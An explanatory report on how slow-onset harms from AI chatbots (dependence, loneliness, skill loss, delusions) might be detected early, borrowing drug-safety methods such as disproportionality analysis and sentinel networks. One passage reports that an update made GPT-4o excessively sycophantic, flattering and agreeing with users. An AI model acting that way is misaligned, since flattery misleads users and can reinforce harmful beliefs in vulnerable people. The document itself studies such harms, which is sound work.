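# Detecting slow-onset harms of new AI products before long-term data exists

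## What is a slow-onset harm, and why is it hard to see early?

A slow-onset harm is one that usually appears months or years after a person starts using a product. Medicine has many examples. Doctors once treated children who lacked growth hormone with an extract from the pituitary glands of dead donors. The treatment seemed successful in its first months, but years later some of the patients died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that a few of the donors had carried.

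AI products may raise the same problem on a larger scale, especially chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and passed one billion active users less than four years later, CTV News reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the figure at 1.2 billion a week. At the end of 2026, nobody has used ChatGPT for much more than four years. If it causes harm that takes five years to appear, the data needed to confirm that do not exist yet, and by the time they do, a large part of humanity will have been exposed. The practical question is what weaker evidence can give a warning sooner, and how far to trust it.

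### The harms that researchers suspect

Most of the possible slow-onset harms are psychological. A person might come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, or grow lonelier as conversations with it replace conversations with people. Delusional beliefs might form or grow stronger, a pattern called chatbot-associated psychosis. Someone who relies on AI for writing or reasoning for years might lose the skill. Children might miss practice they need for their development.

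Almost nothing is known about how often these harms occur. For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) screened about 3,300 records and kept 119 papers on harms to mental health. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and a scoping review maps a field without grading the quality of each study. Thirty-two of the papers are essays, editorials and similar pieces with no data of their own. Diel and colleagues say it is unclear how often the psychological, social and cognitive harms discussed in those pieces occur and how they affect users.

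In the rest of the literature, dependence has the most papers, 36, but 19 of them measured people only once and looked for correlations, which cannot show what came first. One of the few teams to measure people twice followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Researchers mostly measured dependence with questionnaires adapted from ones about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked the adapted versions against a clinical assessment. One team classed 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent, so its scale probably counts a good deal of ordinary habit as dependence.

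On loneliness, Diel and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 21 papers that found a link in both directions, and trials lasting weeks have only begun to separate the two. Loss of skill has the strongest support. Three of the 15 papers on it are experiments, and people who had relied on a chatbot for one task did worse on later ones. But nobody has studied the long-term effect, and the findings on critical thinking contradict each other. Six of the seven papers on delusions are theoretical, and the seventh involved no patients, only chatbots answering scripted prompts from an imaginary user. In this collection, the worry about children's development rests on a single theoretical article.

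That last gap is a problem because children already use these products. Nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 have tried a chatbot, and about three in ten use one daily (Jungco, 2026, *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*). In the underlying survey, 12% had used one for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

Diel and colleagues finished searching in November 2025 and deliberately excluded benefits, so the 119 papers in their review are best read as a record of concerns at that date. Estimating how often those harms occur requires some terms, most of them from drug safety.

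### The vocabulary of early warning

Latency is the time from first use of a product to when the harm can first be observed. If a student starts using a chatbot for essays in 2024 and a teacher could first measure a loss of writing skill in 2027, the latency is three years.

A signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to investigate but short of proof. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, whose definitions drug regulators widely use, requires a possible causal link "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action" (quoted in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*). This threshold is deliberately low. According to *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders*, a signal may rest on anything from one report of a suspected reaction to a randomized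 trial. Reports from three psychiatrists, each describing a patient with the same unusual delusion about the same chatbot, could well be a signal.

Counts mean little without a denominator, the number of people exposed. If one chatbot has 50 cases of some problem among 500 million users and another has 5 among 5 million, the second has ten times the rate. The background rate is how often the same problem occurs in people who do not use the product. If 1 in 1,000 non-users develop it each year, about 1,000 cases a year should appear among a million users even if the product is harmless.

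The remaining terms describe how well a detection method works. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it correctly does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true, and it can be low even when the other two are high. Suppose a company screens 100,000 users, of whom 100 have a harmful dependence, with a questionnaire that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 affected users, but also 1% of the 99,900 unaffected users, which is 999 people. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are true, so the positive predictive value is about 8%. If only 10 users had been affected, it would have been below 1%. A slow harm is rarest in the first years after launch, so early alarms are the most likely to be false.

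### Ten million users and a five-year latency

Suppose ten million people start using a product on the same day, and it eventually harms 1 in 1,000 of them, or 10,000 people. Suppose also that latency follows a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of five years and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural-log scale. A few cases then appear early, half appear by year five, and the rest are spread over a longer period. Nine in ten cases appear between about 2.2 and 11.4 years.

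To find the share of cases that have appeared by a given time, we divide the time in years by five, take the natural logarithm, and divide the result by 0.5. The share is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below that value. For two years, the logarithm of 2/5 is −0.916, and dividing by 0.5 gives −1.83. About 3.3% of the curve lies below that, so about 334 of the 10,000 cases have appeared.

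| Years since launch | Cases so far | Share of all eventual cases | Risk as it appears at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | under 0.1% | less than 1 in a million |
| 2 | about 334 | 3% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 3 | about 1,535 | 15% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | about 9,170 | 92% | 1 in 1,100 |

An analyst who divides cases by users after two years gets a risk thirty times too low, even if the data and arithmetic are correct. Correcting the estimate requires knowing the latency, which nobody knows yet. The same 334 cases would appear by year two if the product harmed 1 person in 10,000 with a median latency of about 2.5 years, or 1 in 100 with a median of nearly eight, although the second product would eventually do a hundred times as much damage. In principle, the year-one counts would distinguish the two (about 35 cases against 2), but counts that small are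 hard to rely on.

The background rate makes the harm even harder to detect. If 1 in 1,000 people develop the same problem every year anyway, these ten million users will have about 10,000 unrelated cases in the first year, and chance alone will typically move that figure by about 100 in either direction. The product's six extra cases are too few to notice against that variation. In the second year the product adds about 328 cases, a rise of 3%, which an analyst could detect only by knowing the background rate more precisely than that. In the third year the rise is 12%, which a good monitoring system has a fair chance of detecting.

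Real users also start at different times. If the same ten million arrive at a steady pace over three years, the total at the end of year three is about 325 cases instead of 1,535, because most of them haven't used the product for long enough. The table also counts every case, whether or not anyone detects it. At a sensitivity of 5%, only about 17 of the 334 cases in year two would be detected.

Those early cases can also mislead because people who are harmed quickly may differ from those who are harmed slowly. They may use the product for more hours, or have been ill beforehand. The adolescents whose anxiety and depression came before their dependence fit this pattern. An accurate description of the first six patients may therefore be a poor description of the 10,000. If all six had a history of mental illness, for instance, a warning addressed to people with such a history would look sensible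 but could miss most of the people eventually harmed.

### From the first case to action

Latency, the time before a harm occurs, is the first of three delays. The second is the time it takes someone to link the harm to the product, and the third is the time it then takes someone to act. These delays can have very different lengths. Ethyl nitrite, an old remedy, had been in use for 127 years before anyone published a report of a death from it. That is longer than a patient's lifetime, so the long delay was in making or publishing the connection.

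The best evidence on the later delays comes from medicines. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers 462 prescription medicines that companies or regulators withdrew over suspected harm, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The researchers searched regulators' databases, World Health Organization lists, reference books and the medical literature. For each medicine, they traced the dates of the launch, the first published report of the adverse reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

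The median time from launch to first report was eight years, or four for drugs launched after 1960. The median time from first report to first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. For a quarter of all the drugs, the first withdrawal came 15 years or more after the first report.

Onakpoya and colleagues found no relation between how quickly doctors spotted a drug's adverse reaction and how quickly regulators then acted on it. First reports have come sooner over the decades, which accounts for most of the fall in the total time from launch to withdrawal. The time from report to action did not consistently shorten for drugs launched after 1960. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to judge whether a drug caused the reaction and because regulators act on reports inconsistently. However, from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within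 five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole set.

The review's figures cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, and a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years. Recent drugs with long delays are therefore missing, which makes the medians for newer drugs look better than they should and may also obscure the relation between fast reports and fast action. The first report of a reaction is also easy to pick out in hindsight, once everyone knows the drug was dangerous. At the time it was one suspicion among thousands, most of which led nowhere, and some of the six years was spent on proper investigation.

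However, many of the reactions in the review, such as immune reactions and liver damage, tend to appear within days or months. Cancer accounted for 13% of the products, and abuse and dependence for 11%. Regulators took a median of six years across all the products, so they probably took longer over those with slow harms.

Even when a drug is linked to deaths, withdrawing it can take years. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) reviewed 95 drugs withdrawn over deaths, 81 of which came onto the market after 1950. Companies or regulators withdrew 38% of those 81 within a year of the first reported death, but 47% stayed on sale for more than two years after it. Countries can also disagree about the same evidence. The first reported death from the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden brought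 it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

So an earlier signal does not by itself protect anyone. It buys time, which regulators and companies have often spent arguing about causation.

### Why AI products are harder to watch than drugs

All of that happened with prescription drugs, the best-monitored consumer market. A prescription records who took which drug, from what date and at what dose, and in many countries that record is linked to the patient's diagnoses. Researchers can therefore follow patients through health records and insurance claims. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a standing programme for this, the Sentinel System, which *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* describes alongside similar schemes for vaccines and devices. Chatbot use leaves no prescription record.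 The company has data on who used the product and for how long, and clinics have data on who fell ill, but the two are usually not linked. Even a count as large as 1.2 billion weekly users is a poor denominator for a slow harm, because it leaves out everyone who has stopped using the product and doesn't show when each person started or how much they use it.

When a product has many users, even a rare harm can affect many people. A harm to 1 user in 1,000 would affect 1.2 million people among ChatGPT's weekly users alone. The speed of uptake matters as much, because a slow-onset harm has had little time to appear in recent users. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 to 1.2 billion in September, so much of its use is recent. If it caused a harm with the five-year latency of the example above, about a third of the eventual cases among people who began in its first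 weeks would have appeared by now, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of the eventual cases among people who began in the past year.

The other difficulty is finding people to compare users with. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), up from a third in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Only about one in four used them daily, according to the summary in Social Science Research Council's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). There are therefore enough non-users to form a comparison group, but they may well differ from users in other ways. Of the 51% who did not use chatbots, 60% cited a lack of interest, The Next Web (2026) reported. People who are not interested in chatbots may differ from users in age, work, schooling and how much company they have, and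 any of those could affect loneliness or mental health regardless of chatbot use. Many non-users also have some exposure to AI, since 60% of American adults read the AI-written summaries above search results, as Southern (2026) noted from the same survey in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

An AI product also keeps changing while people use it. A tablet of metamizole bought in 1999 contained the same molecule as one bought in 1952. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI credited GPT-5.4 with record engagement. In *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) lists his 22 September post on the newer GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol one week after that date, the Chinese outlet 赛博禅心 (2026) reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录*. A person who falls ill after five years of use will have talked to a long series of models with different behavior and safeguards. If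 one version caused the harm, the company may have retired it years before the cases appear, and Diel and colleagues warn that updates can remove old risks and introduce new ones. The difficulty is smaller for harms from features the versions share, such as being available at any hour and never tiring of the user. Those features have remained through every update so far, so it makes sense to look for slow harms there first.

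The hardest problem may be that the suspected outcomes are so common. Some drug harms were noticed because the conditions they caused were rare. When the background rate is close to zero, six cases in the first year can be a signal. In 1989 researchers linked the supplement L-tryptophan to eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a rare disorder of the blood and muscles, and new cases fell sharply after the supplement was withdrawn. Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease is almost unheard of in young adults, so a handful of cases among former growth-hormone patients was enough to raise the alarm, even though the disease had developed slowly.

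Loneliness, anxiety, weak essays and trouble concentrating have no such signature. Suppose one person in ten is already seriously lonely, and a chatbot makes another 1 in every 1,000 users seriously lonely. The share of lonely users rises from 10% to 10.1%. Among ten million users, that is 10,000 people harmed, but neither they nor their doctors have much reason to suspect the chatbot.

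## Can counting reports of suspected harm reveal a slow one?

Drug regulators rely on people to suspect a harm and report it. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited report from a user, relative or clinician that a product may have caused harm, and it requires no proof. For example, a patient who gets a rash after starting a new tablet, or a doctor who finds liver damage with no obvious cause, tells the manufacturer or the national authority, which passes the report on to a shared database.

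The European Union's database, EudraVigilance, holds reports on about 17.9 million cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). It received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. The agency's staff routinely screen the database and other sources, such as medical journals, and that year they picked out 1,201 potential signals for detailed review. The EU's expert safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals in 2025, including some that national authorities had found. About 85% of the 60 were based partly on EudraVigilance data. Staff can't read 1.8 million reports closely, so the method depends on statistics to choose which ones to read.

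### Comparing reports with reports

Reports don't show how many people used a product, and they leave out everyone who had the problem but told nobody. Analysts therefore look for disproportionality, where a problem makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. The other products' reports serve as a proxy for the background rate. This assumes that most of those products are unrelated to the problem, as the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains.

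The calculation starts from a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reports of the problem | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The product | A = 20 | B = 180 |
| All other products | C = 100 | D = 9,700 |

The reporting odds ratio is A/B divided by C/D, or AD/BC. Here it is (20 × 9,700) / (180 × 100), or about 10.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the problem is no more common among this product's reports than among the rest.

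Small counts move around by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval:

exp( ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D) )

The natural logarithm of 10.8 is about 2.38. The four fractions add to 0.0657, whose square root is 0.256, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.50. The interval on the log scale therefore runs from about 1.88 to 2.88, which converts back to a range of 6.5 to 17.8. About three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from A, the 20 reports of interest.

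*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common rule, which is to flag a pair of product and problem when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports. The example passes easily. It would pass even with 3 reports of the problem out of 30 for the product, since the ratio would still be 10.8, with an interval from 3.2 to 36. Someone then has to read the reports for the flagged pair and judge whether the product is a plausible cause.

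So the problem accounts for 10% of this product's reports and about 1% of other products' reports. This doesn't mean that users of the product are ten times as likely to have the problem, because the ratio would be the same whether the 20 reports came from 20,000 users or 20 million. The ratio can also change without any change in users' health. If users sent in 180 more complaints about something trivial, B would rise from 180 to 360 and the ratio would fall to 5.4.

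For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratio to estimate risk or compare the safety of two products, and they don't accept a low ratio as proof of safety. According to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, nobody has verified the vast majority of the high ratios that this kind of analysis has flagged as signals.

The method works best when the problem is rare. Suppose a product has 200 reports, five of which exist only because the product causes the problem. If the problem makes up 1% of other products' reports, an analyst would expect two reports and find seven. The ratio is 3.5, with an interval of 1.6 to 7.7, which counts as a signal. If the problem makes up 10% of other products' reports, the analyst would expect 20 and find 25. The ratio is then 1.3, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.0, so the same five cases produce no signal. Cutroneo and colleagues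 recommend health records over spontaneous reports for common conditions such as heart disease and cancer, and loneliness and anxiety are even more common than those.

### Reactions with a longer onset

Nothing in the table concerns time, so it isn't obvious that a delay should matter. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* (Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it does, using 38,017 reports that the Dutch national centre had received since 1986. The reports covered 3,247 pairs of a drug and a suspected reaction, each with a median time of at least seven days from starting the drug to the reaction.

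One study compared the reporting odds ratio, a measure of disproportionality, with a method based on timing. The timing method compared when a reaction occurred with one drug and with all other drugs, on the theory that a true reaction has a typical timing and a coincidence can happen at any point. Disproportionality had a sensitivity of 0.60 to 0.87, depending on how many reports and how long an onset the researchers required. The timing method had a sensitivity of 0.08 to 0.34. In the subset where it did best, 96% of the drug-reaction pairs it detected were also detected by disproportionality.

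Disproportionality performed better when the onset was longer. Among pairs with at least five reports, its sensitivity rose from 0.60 with a seven-day cut-off for the median onset to 0.75 with a 60-day cut-off.

This offers little reassurance. The longest cut-off was 60 days, so there is no separate figure for reactions that take years. Scholl and colleagues counted a reaction as real if the product label listed it. A slow reaction that nobody had ever connected to its drug would not be on the label, so it would not count as a miss. Some reactions may also have been added to the label because of a high ratio, although Scholl and colleagues think there were few of these. Every pair had at least five reports, so harms that hardly anyone reported could not lower the sensitivity.

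Both methods had positive predictive values of 0.93 or above, mostly because the sample contained so many known reactions. The published figures imply that roughly nine in ten of the pairs were already on a label, so an analyst picking pairs at random would have been right about 90% of the time. Because the study pooled three decades of reports, it shows that disproportionality eventually flagged most of the known reactions, but not how early it would have flagged them.

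Some slow harms turn up in these databases. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* (Sohn, 2026) describes an analysis of US reports of cancer in people taking drugs for rheumatoid arthritis. The median time to onset ranged from 3.6 to 7.1 years for an older class of drugs and from 0.8 to 1.7 years for a newer class. Part of that gap may exist because the newer drugs have had less time to produce late reports. A drug that has been on sale for five years, for example, cannot yet have produced a report of cancer after seven years of use. The same limit applies to reports about chatbots today.

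Cancer is easier to report, though, because it comes with a diagnosis and a date, and people on long-term arthritis drugs see doctors regularly. A gradual loss of writing skill has no diagnosis or date, and no regular appointment where someone would check for it.

### Why people report late reactions less

The longer a harm takes to appear, the less likely anyone is to connect it to its cause. Scholl and colleagues point out that people may no longer associate a health complaint with a drug they took long ago, and may wrongly blame a drug for something that happened by coincidence the day after they took it. Both errors skew the database of reports toward quick reactions.

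People may be less likely to suspect a drug once they have stopped taking it, so reports can miss harms that appear later. *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset* (Karimi, Star and colleagues, 2013) found apparent evidence of this in the World Health Organization's global database. It compared six drugs usually taken for three weeks or less with six taken for three months or more. The typical reported onset of hepatitis was 7.5 days for the short courses and 28 days for the long ones. An earlier study that followed patients forward in time found a median onset of 42 days for liver injury caused by drugs. Karimi and colleagues could not rule out that some of the early cases were viral infections.

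If the same is true of chatbots, former users will be badly underrepresented. Someone who relied on a chatbot throughout school and struggles to write reports at work five years after stopping is unlikely to complain to the company that made it.

How soon reports reveal a harm also depends on whether people have been told to look for it. Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, studied one reaction for each of six drugs in US data. Disproportionality produced a signal within 2 to 10 months for the three reactions that were on the label at launch, and took 18 to 44 months for the three that were not.

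Slow reporting explains much of that difference. The median time from a reaction to a report was 173 to 328 days before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued advisories about the three unlisted reactions, and 16 to 87 days afterwards. For pancreatitis with exenatide, a diabetes drug, the signal took almost three years or longer to appear, depending on the statistic. Hashiguchi and colleagues calculated that if each late report had arrived 15 days after the reaction, the signal would have appeared within about five months of launch.

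The six cases were hand-picked and had all received wide media coverage, and the study excluded reactions that take a long time to develop, such as cancer. For a slow harm, a reporting delay of several months would add to a latency of several years. The process is also somewhat circular, because people promptly report the harms they have heard about, but regulators need those reports to know what to warn them about.

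### What publicity does to the numbers

A warning can also produce far too many reports. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* tracks reports to New Zealand's national monitoring centre after patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine had to switch to a generic version. The centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any news coverage, about 26 after newspaper stories, and about 79 during four months of television coverage.

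Publicity can raise the number of reports in two ways. It can prompt people to report symptoms they would have had anyway, and it can cause symptoms by making people expect them (the nocebo effect). Lawsuits and regulatory action also affect reporting, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

Disproportionality gives some protection against publicity. If publicity about a product doubles all its reports, A and B both double and the ratio stays at 10.8. But news stories are usually about a particular harm. If they triple the reports of that harm and don't change the others, A goes from 20 to 60 and the ratio rises to 32.

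Researchers disagree about how much publicity affects signal detection in practice. Cutroneo and colleagues note that the effect is smaller in the latest studies than in earlier ones. The fact that reports follow a news story is no reason to dismiss them, since the FDA's advisories seem to have brought in real cases sooner. Checking when each harm began can help rule out coverage as the cause. Coverage cannot have caused a harm that began before it, though it may still have led the person to blame the product.

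### Self-reported harm from chatbots

The closest thing to a set of spontaneous reports about chatbots comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. It collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 of these accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

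Pairs of clinicians read the 185 accounts and judged that 102 clearly described delusional beliefs. Agreement between the two readers was only moderate, which is understandable because they had only short accounts written afterwards. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. More than half of the accounts mentioned social isolation, about one in six mentioned a lost job, and four described a death by suicide. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say that the accounts are not evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

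This signal seems strong enough to justify investigation. Delusions that a chatbot is conscious are unusual and easy to connect to the product, and clinicians found the same pattern in dozens of separate accounts. But we can learn very little about rates from the accounts, because the data don't show what share of affected people found the form. If one in ten did, the 126 accounts that featured ChatGPT stand for 1,260 cases. If one in ten thousand did, they stand for 1.26 million.

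Timing is nearly as hard to recover. Only 64 accounts gave a length of use, with a median of 12 months. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, but the median is weak evidence of how long harm takes to develop, because nobody could have used ChatGPT for much more than three years by then and there is no comparison group of unharmed users. Only 86 accounts gave the month in which the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user. The cluster might reflect either change or the growing number of users. It might also reflect recall, since the form opened in August 2025 and recent months were easier to remember.

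The results also depend on who fills in the form. Loss of insight, which means not recognizing that one's beliefs are part of an illness, was 38 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts. That makes sense, since people in the middle of a delusion rarely report that they are deluded. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appeared in 55% of first-hand accounts but only 9% of second-hand ones. This difference may be mostly due to the second-hand form, which had no field for previous diagnoses.

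Other researchers have had the same trouble finding cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also used self-reported cases, which its researchers had to solicit through channels with limited reach.

A larger collection would let researchers look for disproportionality, but they would need the right comparison. If every chatbot makes people equally dependent, comparing one chatbot's reports with the others' gives a ratio of about 1, however great the harm. This comparison would miss slow harms from any feature that all chatbots share. Comparing chatbots with search engines or games could reveal those harms, as long as people report problems with all of these products to the same place and are about equally willing to report them.

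### News stories and social media posts

Public databases of AI incidents are a second source, and most of their entries come from the news. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched two of them for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 8 full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

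That nearly tenfold rise shrank to a rise from one individual case in 2024 to three in 2025 once Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about a trend. The monitor can list one event several times when articles about it appear more than four days apart. In the other database, the AI Incident Database, a single entry can cover many instances. Its 12 matches for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, mainly because one entry covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and another covered chatbot characters on several platforms.

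Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes up three things, which can be written as a product:

reports = people exposed × risk per person × share of cases reported

The number of reports depends on how many people use a product, how risky it is, and how readily they report harm, and each of these can change without the others. ChatGPT reportedly grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. If the risk and reporting habits had stayed the same, and the harm were immediate, that growth alone would have raised reports about sixfold. If the harm were slow, the rise would come later.

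They could estimate a trend only by using figures published by OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use instead of incident reports. They estimate that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share with bad responses fell from about 60% to 33%. These figures don't measure how many people came to harm, and they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

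Slow harms are among the least likely to get into these databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database has to pick up the report and count it as in scope. If half of the cases that reach each filter pass it, one in 64 gets into the database. If a fifth pass each one, about one in 15,600 does. A dramatic death with a chat log might have odds close to one in 64, while years of growing isolation could easily have odds of one in 15,600 or worse.

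Social media is faster and doesn't depend on journalists. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model derived 12 categories and 47 subcategories from these posts, then sorted the posts into them. One subcategory, grief over the loss of an AI companion, has about 8,500 posts. These spiked within days of OpenAI first replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and again when it retired GPT-4o permanently in February 2026.

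The filter is less accurate than it first appears. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected, and they report a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.70 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.97. The precision suggests that around 170,000 of the 575,000 posts it kept are not about AI harm. The recall is based on equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, but the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. The reported figures imply one mistake among the 50 rejected posts. If that rate held for all rejected posts, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall would be about 0.80. This estimate is based on a single mistake, so the true recall could be well above or below it.

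The larger difficulty for slow harms is that the spikes came from events with a date. A product change upsets many people in the same week, so their posts stand out. People who become dependent on a chatbot do so in different months and post about it only if and when they notice, so their posts would produce at most a gradual rise. Posts about AI harm rose throughout the period anyway as more people used AI. Rowe and colleagues therefore also track each subcategory as a share of all harm posts, which works on the same principle as disproportionality and has the same weaknesses. Almost half of the posts fall under general user frustration, so a surge in complaints about software bugs would make the other harms look rarer.

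Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the public. Still, the collection could be a good place to find harms that nobody has thought of. It has a subcategory for addiction, dependency and over-reliance, and might well contain the first descriptions of a slow harm.

### What a useful report would contain

Better forms would help with some of these problems. The table compares five basic fields with the form the Human Line Project gave to relatives and friends.

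| Field | On the second-hand form? | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes | Comparing one product's reports with another's |
| Model version | No | Linking a cluster of reports to an update |
| Start date | No | Measuring latency and grouping people who started together |
| Intensity of use | No | Checking whether heavy users report more harm |
| Outcome date | Free text ("When did this happen?") | Putting events in order, including any publicity |

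Few users know which model version they were talking to, let alone which ones they used two years earlier. Companies have this information, so a reporting button inside the product could, with the user's consent, automatically attach the version history and hours of use. A relative filling in a form elsewhere could not supply these details. The outcome date is harder to establish for slow harms such as dependence, which develop gradually. A form could instead ask when someone first noticed a change, and whether they had similar problems before they started using the product.

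Any official reporting channel would also need these fields to be of much use in detecting slow harms. Suppose a channel received 60 reports of dependence from people who had started using a chatbot in 2023 and 60 from people who had started in 2026. If the company disclosed that 10 million people had started in 2023 and 60 million in 2026, the reporting rates would be 6 per million and 1 per million. A slow harm would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if early adopters used the chatbot more heavily, which the intensity field could help to check, or if they were more inclined to complain.

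Even then, 6 per million would be the rate at which people report dependence, and the real rate could be a hundred times higher. To measure the real rate, someone has to examine a known group of people, including those who never report a problem.

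## What can doctors and therapists notice before the statistics do?

Family doctors look after known groups of people, most of whom will never report anything to a regulator. A sentinel network makes use of this by having a fixed group of clinicians regularly report defined cases among their patients. The Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors, runs one of the oldest of these networks. It began in 1964 as the Weekly Returns Service, according to *Incidence of Lower Respiratory Tract Infections and Atopic Conditions in Boys*, and is best known for tracking influenza in England.

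Every practice in the network uses the same definition of a flu-like illness and reports every week, even if it has had no cases. A report of zero cases shows that doctors were looking, whereas an absence of spontaneous reports can mean that nobody was ill or that nobody wrote in. English patients also register with a practice, so researchers know how many people the network covers, including those who never visit. *Assessing Optimal Target Populations for Influenza Vaccination Programmes* used the number of people who consulted a doctor each week and the size of the monitored population, both split into five age groups, to calculate a weekly rate for each group.

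The panel grew from just over 150 practices and 1.5 million patients in the mid-2010s to 1,879 practices and 17.6 million patients by October 2021, according to *The Impact of Point-of-Care Testing for Influenza on Antimicrobial Stewardship (PIAMS)*. The rates stay comparable as long as the new practices have patients similar to those in the old ones.

A network's size matters more when the harm is rare. If a harm affects 1 person in 100,000 each year, the smaller network would have about 15 cases a year and the larger one about 176. Either network can detect these cases only if the patients see a doctor who knows what to look for. Someone has to notice a pattern before anyone can write a case definition for an unanticipated harm.

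### Eight cases of a rare cancer

From about 1940 to 1971, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone estrogen, to prevent miscarriage. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston saw several young women with a rare vaginal cancer, clear cell adenocarcinoma. The hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50.

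Howard Ulfelder, one of the doctors who made the connection to DES, told the epidemiologist Clapp how it happened. A patient had told her doctor that her mother took the drug while pregnant. A group of gynecologists got talking about their patients in a hospital elevator, and the others started asking their own patients about DES.

Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer then tested the idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971). They took seven of these patients and one from elsewhere, and matched each with four women without the cancer who were born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had, as Sestili recounts in *Genital Tract Anomalies and Cancer in Females Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*.

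Chance is a poor explanation for this. Each patient's mother was one of five in her matched group. If the drug were unrelated to the cancer, the one mother in a group who had taken it would be the patient's mother one time in five. The probability of that happening in all seven groups is (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000. Later in 1971, the Food and Drug Administration told doctors not to prescribe DES in pregnancy.

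Eight cases were enough for a warning because the background rate was close to zero and doctors asked about exposure. The risk to each exposed daughter was fairly small, about 1 in 750 according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, which also puts the number of pregnant women treated at 2 to 4 million. Clinicians can recognize a slow harm from its first few cases, but they still have to wait for those cases to appear. These patients were 15 to 22 years old when they were diagnosed, and by 1971 doctors had been prescribing the drug for three decades.

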